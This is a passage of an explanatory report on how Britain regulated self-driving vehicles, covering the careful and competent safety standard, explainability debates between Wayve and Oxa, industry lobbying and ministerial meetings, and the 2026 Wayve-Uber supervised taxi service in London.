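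The careful and competent standard is even harder to test. The last row of the table assigns careful and competent drivers half the average death rate, but this is an assumption, and nobody has measured the true figure. National averages include people who were drunk, tired or looking at a phone. An MP made this point in a debate published by Westminster Brief, the day after a ride in a Wayve car that the MP found reassuring. The UK government acknowledged in its 2025 call for evidence that removing such drivers from the statistics would involve subjective judgements and be limited by gaps in the data. A fair comparison should also match road type, weather and time of day, which leaves fewer incidents to count.

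Injuries are a more useful measure than deaths because they happen more often. In 2022 Britain had about one person killed or seriously injured for every 11 million miles driven, so 33 million miles without such a casualty would be enough to show that a fleet at least matched the average. A large fleet could drive that far. Waymo had covered 56.7 million miles with nobody at the wheel by January 2025, and reported 85% fewer serious-injury crashes than human drivers. Waymo's mileage would still prove little about deaths, because a fleet no safer than the average British driver would have about a 75% chance of driving that far without a death.

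Waymo's results also come from a different system and from American cities. In *Who’s driving the future of autonomous transport in London?* (2026), members of the London Assembly Transport Committee were not convinced that US safety studies would necessarily hold on London's roads. They had also heard about cars hesitating and making unexpected manoeuvres.

Simulation and track tests can fill some of the gap. A developer can simulate a child stepping out from behind a bus ten thousand times, at different speeds and in different light, and compare one version of the software with the next. If the simulator is realistic, the results show how the system handles the cases the developer included, but not how often those cases arise in traffic or which cases the developer missed. Monitoring vehicles in service captures real conditions, and near misses can reveal a problem before anyone is hurt,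 but this evidence is available only once the vehicles are on the road.

The government has funded some work on the problem through DriveSafeAI, Wayve's project with the University of Warwick. Warwick's Siddartha Khastgir had told MPs that it would be difficult to turn the "careful and competent" standard into something engineers could implement.

### What Wayve and techUK wanted regulators to judge

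Gates set out Wayve's position in an article that techUK published in April 2023. She asked for legislation to allow commercial services without a safety operator. She argued that general methods of checking AI would not be enough for cars, and that regulators who know the industry, such as the Vehicle Certification Agency, should assess each system using safety cases and vehicle-specific rules. She therefore welcomed the government's AI white paper, which gave the job of regulating AI to each sector's existing regulators.

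A safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer but leaves it considerable freedom in how to make the argument. That freedom suits a company that has no separate modules to show an inspector. In the same article, Gates criticised HD maps as a commercial burden rather than a legal one.

Kendall had been content with the Law Commissions' proposals. He said Wayve was most excited about the distinction between user-in-charge and no-user-in-charge vehicles, which would help the public understand which systems they could rely on and which still needed a driver's attention. According to the Scottish Law Commission, many other organisations had told the Commissions that government must be able to revise the rules as the technology changed.

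By 2025 the industry was concerned that the Statement of Safety Principles might become an extra technical test. In its reply to the call for evidence, techUK said a statement of principles was "not an appropriate technical mechanism" for assessing a vehicle's safety, and that officials should instead examine the manufacturer's safety case, among other things. It also wanted the principles to "in no way undermine or vary from" the broader UN regulation then being prepared. A single set of rules saves companies that sell in many countries a lot of repeated work.

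### What the draft principles would require

The draft statement came out for consultation in June 2026. The Department for Transport's *Automated vehicles* (2026) proposed requiring the same level of safety as careful and competent drivers, and no higher. The department rejected a numerical target because early British fleets would be too small to produce statistically meaningful results, and collision figures would come too late for a decision on authorisation.

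The department chose to assess behaviour instead. Its ten principles cover matters such as obeying traffic law, anticipating hazards, driving predictably and dealing safely with emergency services. The agency that runs Britain's driving tests has adapted its examiners' framework for self-driving vehicles, working with the Vehicle Certification Agency. Officials intend to use it first for commercial pilot schemes and expect it to support authorisation later. None of the ten principles requires a particular map or software design, so a learned system and a modular one would face the same test.

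The weak point in the department's reasoning is its assumption that vehicles showing careful and competent behaviours will collectively be as safe as careful and competent drivers. A human who handles one awkward junction well will probably manage a similar one, but a neural network may not, because a difference that a person would hardly notice can greatly change how it drives. Examiners would need to test many variations of each situation to find this out, which brings back much of the problem of scale the department was trying to avoid.

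Principle 10 affects learned systems most directly. It would require vehicles to take account of the territory where they operate. Where a safety assessment relies on comparisons with human drivers or on "data derived from human drivers", the data should represent comparable places and British drivers who are unimpaired, attentive and law-abiding. The wording leaves it unclear whether this covers the recordings used to train a network or only the evidence used to assess it. If it covers training data, Wayve might have to justify using recordings from abroad and show that it had removed speeding and other bad habits from its data. Otherwise, Wayve could train on any recordings and would need British evidence only for the assessment.

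*Automated vehicles* (2026) summarises the 80 responses the department received at the earlier stage, including seven from vehicle manufacturers or developers of the technology and eleven from safety and road-user groups. Respondents still disagreed over whether the careful and competent standard was too low. Several industry respondents thought comparison with human drivers unnecessary, given the UN rules and the safety case. Critics said the plans relied too heavily on safety cases written by manufacturers, with too little independent scrutiny, and compared this unfavourably with the regulation of medicines.

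Respondents also disagreed about near misses. Many wanted companies to report them, but a number of industry respondents opposed including them in the annual comparison with human drivers, calling such measures neither useful nor practical. Another respondent pointed out that there would usually be no human data to compare them with. That is a fair objection to the comparison, but the data is still worth collecting, because deaths are so rare that a regulator could learn little from them for years. Without near misses, it would depend even more on the company's own account of its system.

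By September 2026 the draft had support from at least one transport trade body, ITS UK, whose *Response to the Consultation on Automated Vehicles* (2026) called it a strong and sensible foundation.

### The argument over explanation

At the 2022 hearing Ruth Cadbury said that as a cyclist or pedestrian she looks at a driver to judge what the car will do, and cannot do this with a self-driving vehicle. Kendall answered that Wayve's system sees all around the vehicle and is always attentive. Newman agreed that the technology could make the decisions, but said it also had to be explainable. He argued that after an incident the company should be able to explain why the vehicle drove as it did, fix anything that was wrong and prove that the fix worked.

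Newman wanted to build this in from the start. Oxbotica's software first detected that there was "stuff" nearby, then whether it was moving and how, and only then whether it was a cyclist or a horse. A vehicle could therefore be cautious around an object that the software couldn't classify. Oxbotica also used machine learning, but engineers could check the intermediate results from these layers. Newman also said that the burden of proof was rightly different in a mine and on Kensington High Street. Oxa later concentrated on ports, airports and factories, so it has a narrower range of situations to account for.

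The government has so far kept explainability out of the principles. In 2025 it called explainability "a core enabler of regulating AI safety", but expected it to be most useful in monitoring and investigations. It said the wider rules might set requirements for companies. It also proposed to leave out cyber resilience and driving without human monitoring. Of the 61 respondents who gave a view on these three omissions, 61% agreed and 26% disagreed. Most of those who disagreed wanted explainability, cyber resilience or both included. The 2026 draft still omits them. Unless the wider rules add a requirement, Wayve could get authorisation without being able to explain an individual decision by its network.

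Some respondents raised a related danger, that self-driving vehicles might vary less than human drivers and so consistently make the same mistake in the same situation. A fault in shared software affects every car that runs it. Modular systems carry this risk too, but an engineer can often correct a faulty rule and check what depends on it, whereas retraining a single network to fix its driving at one junction may change how it drives at another.

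Wayve replies that nobody can write a rule for everything that happens on a road. Kendall told MPs that its car had indicated and driven around a fallen tree after a storm, among other traffic. Gates said that proof would come from the safety case, which industry experts would examine. Wayve has also developed language models, LINGO, that generate descriptions of what the car is doing and why. These may help engineers find errors, but a plausible description does not prove that the stated reason caused the action.

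O'Malley writes in *Britain might actually win the self-driving car war* that whether end-to-end learning will outperform rules-based systems "remains an open question". Even if it does, better average driving would not show that fixes to the software are safe. Newman told MPs that the industry still had to invent the technology for assuring frequent software updates. For Wayve, this would mean showing test results from before and after each update, including for situations the update was not meant to affect.

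## How did the industry press for faster deployment after the Act passed?

After the Act passed, the companies and the SMMT wanted ministers to write the detailed rules soon and to let some services start before those rules were complete. Ministers eventually agreed to the early start, although the full rules were delayed.

### The target moves from 2025 to 2027

In 2022 ministers expected the first self-driving vehicles to be in service by 2025. By the time the Act passed, the Conservative government was promising 2026. Labour took office in July 2024 and later settled on the second half of 2027, as Kleinman reported in *UK driverless cars coming in 2027* for the BBC in May 2025. The Department for Transport told the BBC it was "working quickly" but gave no reason for the later date. The change of government did not necessarily cause the delay, since officials had a great deal of regulation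 to write whoever was in power.

The SMMT's chief executive, Mike Hawes, had an introductory call with the new roads minister, Lilian Greenwood, on 17 July 2024, less than two weeks after the election. According to the Department for Transport, they discussed the SMMT's priorities, which included putting the Act into effect. That spring, Hawes had warned that delay could push self-driving cars back to nearer 2030.

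Andrew Macdonald, a senior vice-president at Uber, told the BBC in May 2025 that the company was "ready to go" in the UK as soon as the regulations were ready. He was riding across central London in a Ford fitted with Wayve's software, seven cameras and a radar. The car dealt with roadworks, delivery bikes and pedestrians in the road, and the safety driver never touched the controls. The ride was good publicity, though a single trip is little evidence of how well the technology works.

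Macdonald told Kleinman that the United States and China were ahead largely because companies had developed most of the technology there. He did not claim that Britain had fallen behind. Kendall, by contrast, had warned MPs in 2022 that slow legislation would send intellectual property abroad.

### The decision to bring pilots forward

On 10 June 2025 the government announced that companies could run commercial pilots from spring 2026, including some without a safety driver. Passengers might book these rides through an app. Peter Kyle, then the Technology Secretary, said ministers were "bringing timelines forward", and the Department for Transport praised Wayve and Oxa. The same day, Wayve and Uber announced plans for a London trial.

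The matching announcements suggest the companies knew the date in advance, but they do not show who persuaded whom. The department had told the BBC in May that it was already "exploring options for short-term trials and pilots", so Uber's interview cannot have given officials the idea, though private conversations before then might have. Waymo also had an interest in the decision and had met the Transport Secretary, Heidi Alexander, four weeks before the announcement.

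The pilots did not change the 2027 target. Ministers introduced the Act's APS permits for taxi-like and bus-like services early, while work continued on the rest of the rules. The bus-like category matters to Oxa because a permit could let it run a shuttle on British roads. The department cited Oxa's work on similar services in the United States in its announcement.

Hawes (2025), in *Broad backing for self-driving cars is vital*, welcomed the acceleration but said "the right secondary legislation" was still needed. He repeated the SMMT's forecasts for growth and jobs. He also acknowledged that pilots would need the consent of local authorities, and that the rules should reflect the priorities of disabled passengers and the emergency services. The article called more for speed and public support than for specific changes to the rules.

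Much of the detailed lobbying could now take place through official consultations. The request for evidence in December 2025 was the fourth on implementing the Act since that summer, according to *Regulating the future* (Allchorne, Folan and McCabe, 2026). On 23 April 2026 the government published its response to the consultation on permits and put the regulations before Parliament, according to *Automated Passenger Services Permitting Scheme* (Lightwood, 2026). The regulations took effect on 15 May. Companies could now apply for a permit, and in that sense the government had kept its promise of spring 2026.

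By then, company representatives and an official agreed that progress on regulation was helping to attract investment, Hersey (2026) reported in *UK's automated vehicle regulation is boosting investment, official says*. Wayve had announced its latest funding round the month before. The claim is plausible, but everyone making it had a reason to want it believed. Wayve's investors were also buying into a business that sells to carmakers in several countries.

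### Who met ministers and officials?

The Department for Transport publishes quarterly lists of outside meetings, such as *DfT ministerial external meetings, April to June 2025* (2025). The table counts days rather than meetings, because two ministers sometimes recorded the same conversation separately. The figures for officials are minimums.

| Organisation | Ministers, July 2024 to December 2025 | Senior officials, April to December 2025 |
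|---|---|---|
| Wayve | 1 day: 29 August 2024 | 6 days: 3 April, 17 July, 16 October, 7 November, 9 and 16 December |
| Oxa | None | None found |
| Waymo | 4 days: 9 December 2024; 13 May, 15 July and 22 October 2025 | 3 days: 7 April, 13 May, 22 October |
| Uber | 3 days: 28 January, 22 April and 8 October 2025 | 1 day: 13 May |
| Tesla | 2 days: 28 January and 15 October 2025 | 1 day: 19 June |
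| SMMT | 9 days: 17 July, 16 October and 26 November 2024; 13 January, 5 February, 7 April, 2 July, 4 and 25 November 2025 | 11 days, mostly on electric vehicles |
| Unite and GMB unions | 7 days: 31 July, 12 September and 26 November 2024; 14 January, 4, 9 and 11 December 2025 | None found |
| Road safety organisations | 5 days: 23 and 30 July, 7 October, 6 and 13 November 2024 | 1 day: 3 April |

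Waymo met ministers more often than Wayve did. Its first meeting was with Greenwood in December 2024, to discuss its British plans and "any barriers" to them, according to the Department for Transport. The department also recorded that two ministers met the company in July 2025 about accessibility and safety. Alexander met Waymo again on 22 October, as did another minister, Simon Lightwood, to discuss the announcement of self-driving vehicles in London.

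Wayve's only listed ministerial meeting was Greenwood's visit to its head office for a test-drive presentation, but it had regular contact with officials. The Department for Transport's *DfT's permanent secretaries meetings, April to June 2025* (2025) lists a "monthly meeting" between Wayve and Claire Wren, a senior official who also met Waymo and Tesla. *DfT's permanent secretaries meetings, July to September 2025* (2025) lists another in July. *DfT senior officials' meetings, October to December 2025* (2026) lists three updates for Wren on Wayve's deployment plans, and a demonstration. Wayve may have needed ministers less because it already met regularly with the people running the policy.

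The meeting totals for the SMMT and Uber are misleading because many of the meetings were about subjects other than self-driving. The SMMT met ministers on nine days, but the Act was on the stated agenda only for the call in July 2024. The other meetings were mostly about electric vehicles and insurance, or were annual dinners. Uber discussed VAT in April 2025 and taxi reform in October. The Department for Transport said Uber's January meeting was about the company's "ambitions" in the UK, which could well have included robotaxis. Tesla's January meeting was about electric vehicles, but its October one was about self-driving.

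Unite and GMB met ministers on seven days and discussed taxis or private hire on four of them. None of the stated purposes of these meetings, or of those with road safety organisations, mentions self-driving. But on 28 October 2025 Lightwood chaired a discussion of access to self-driving vehicles with four charities for disabled people, including Guide Dogs and the Royal National Institute of Blind People, as the Department for Transport's *DfT ministerial external meetings, October to December 2025* (2026) shows.

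The Department for Transport's lists cover only permanent secretaries, directors general and the officials responsible for major programmes, so they omit meetings with the more junior staff who draft regulations. That may be why a "monthly" meeting with Wayve appears only twice in six months. The lists also omit letters and phone messages, and summarise each conversation in one line. Greenwood attended a private lunch with unnamed "industry leaders" from the connected vehicle industry in September 2024, and Wayve or Oxa could have been there. The lists do not cover contact with other departments.

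Wayve also continued to offer politicians test rides. One MP found a ride reassuring and the next day asked the minister for a timetable for the remaining regulations, in a Commons debate published by Westminster Brief. The MP also pressed for higher safety expectations, and might have asked for the timetable without the ride.

### The agreement with the business department

On 12 May 2026, three days before permit applications opened, Wayve signed a memorandum of understanding with the Department for Business and Trade. The memorandum is not legally binding and commits no public money. The department published a shortened version (Department for Business and Trade, 2026), and the full text is available on request.

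Wayve agreed to share what it learns from passenger services, to inform regulation and good practice. It also agreed to keep creating skilled jobs and to support common international rules for automated driving. The department promised to help develop the skills the industry needs and to promote British AI in export markets. Both intend to work on ways to show that automated vehicles are safe. The published text does not specify a number of jobs, an amount of investment or a deadline.

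The department's most useful promise to Wayve is to use the company's deployment plan when working with "supportive" local authorities to open up more places to operate. A permit needs local consent, so one part of government has agreed to help a company find willing councils while another decides whether its service should have a permit. The promise covers only "supportive" authorities, so it does not commit the department to winning over councils that object.

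Sharing data could also give Wayve some influence over later rules. Regulators need evidence from real services, and few companies can supply it. But if most of the evidence comes from one developer, officials will mainly see the problems that developer has met and chosen to report. In the UK government's *Government and Wayve sign partnership to accelerate Britain's self driving future*, Kyle, by then Business Secretary, presented the agreement as support for a growing British company. Kendall said that strengthening the industry would create "thousands of skilled jobs across the supply chain", a larger claim than any in the published memorandum.

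### Two legal routes to a London taxi service

A company can already test on public roads without a special permit if its vehicles are legal and insured and a licensed person is ready to take control. It needs further permission to carry paying passengers.

An APS permit allows a service with or without a safety driver. The Driver and Vehicle Standards Agency (DVSA), which runs Britain's driving tests, issues permits on the Transport Secretary's behalf. In London it must ask Transport for London (TfL), the capital's transport authority, for consent. In *Automated passenger services permitting in London*, Connick (2026), a deputy director at CCAV, explained this division of work to the London Assembly, the elected body that scrutinises the mayor. Connick said a national agency could apply safety standards consistently while local authorities considered the effects on their roads and transport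 plans.

The second route is an ordinary private hire licence, the kind that covers minicabs. This form of licensing is older than the Act and requires a licensed driver who sits in the driver's seat, stays ready to intervene and is legally responsible for the whole journey.

Wayve and Uber used private hire licences when they began carrying paying passengers on 3 September 2026. TfL had approved up to 15 cars for a year. Customers who order certain kinds of Uber may get a Wayve-driven Ford Mustang Mach-E at no extra cost, and can switch to an ordinary car before it arrives. Wayve says the service covers all of London except the airports.

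Wayve called this the UK's first autonomous ride-hailing service, although it also described the rides as supervised. Cars with a supervising driver do not meet the Act's definition of autonomous travel. The wording also matters commercially, because the Act lets ministers reserve some marketing terms for authorised vehicles. Someone who buys a car with Wayve's hands-off system and takes "autonomous" literally might stop watching the road.

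The permit scheme had produced no driverless service by then. *Why London's first robotaxi still has a driver in the seat* (Popa, 2026), published the day after the launch, reported that no operator had completed even the first stage of the process in London. TaxiPoint reported that Waymo, which was testing in the city, had been aiming to start a pilot in the spring or summer.

### Objections from drivers, Londoners and the Assembly

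In a YouGov survey in June 2026, 42% of Londoners opposed self-driving taxis and 29% supported them. Macdonald had told the BBC that new customers soon stop feeling nervous. That may be true of people who choose to take a ride, but it is weak evidence about those who would refuse one, or who would share the road with the cars without using them.

Drivers have more to lose. Andy Prendergast, GMB's national secretary, told the BBC that the government must fully consider the "significant social implications", including unemployment. Greenwood answered, in TaxiPoint's *Gradual self-driving vehicle rollout to involve engagement with taxi driver groups*, that the change would be gradual and that ministers would consult taxi and private hire drivers. A slow introduction gives drivers time to find other work, but it doesn't replace their income. Drivers also can't expect to gain much as passengers,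 at least at first. Uber says its driverless rides in the United States cost the same as rides with a driver.

In October 2026 the London Assembly's Transport Committee published its report on self-driving services. The committee doubted that American safety results would apply in London, and it also examined congestion, access and local powers. A shared shuttle that takes people out of private cars could reduce congestion, but a taxi that attracts passengers from buses, or drives around empty between bookings, would add to it. Access is also harder to judge from the present service. A driver can help someone with a wheelchair or a heavy bag, and a driverless taxi would need another way to do so.

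The committee's chair, Caroline Russell, had already asked why TfL could only consent to permits rather than issue them. Connick replied that the Law Commissions had recommended a national system, partly because the usual categories make less sense without a driver. If a hired car can drive itself to its destination, there is little difference between a car club and a minicab. The government had no plans to change the roles, though it would review them as services grew. TfL can therefore refuse a service, but the DVSA is in charge of the permit. A national system gives companies one set of safety standards, though they still need consent in each area.

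### Was the law holding the technology back?

Neither the law nor the technology was ready for the original 2025 target. Britain had no permit scheme in 2025, and Kendall had said in 2022 that Wayve's cars still needed safety operators. Passing the Act sooner would have removed one obstacle but would not have made Wayve's software ready.

By May 2025 the law was stopping companies from selling driverless rides in Britain, but it probably held some back more than others. Waymo already ran driverless taxis in American cities, so it could reasonably argue that British law was its main obstacle, although it still had to adapt its system to London. Wayve was still using safety drivers. Uber's claim to be ready was therefore stronger for its partners with driverless services abroad than for Wayve, in whose car Macdonald made the claim.

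From 15 May 2026, companies could apply to run services without a driver. Popa calls the reason for keeping a driver in Wayve's cars "legal rather than technical". That is correct about the private hire licence, but it doesn't explain why Wayve and Uber chose that licence. The sixteen weeks between the scheme's opening and their launch may have been too short to get a permit. Wayve and Uber may have wanted more experience with passengers before removing the driver, or the system may not have been ready. Figures on how often the drivers take over, and why, would help to show which of these reasons applied.

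The supervised service did not need the new permit scheme because it could use the existing private hire route, although TfL would still have had to agree to license the cars. Nissan can also sell cars with Wayve's hands-off system without authorisation under the Act, because the driver remains responsible. The remaining legal barrier mainly affects cars that drive themselves outside the pilot scheme. In June 2026 ministers still expected the full framework by late 2027, according to the Transport Committee's *Letter from the Minister for Roads and Buses* (2026).
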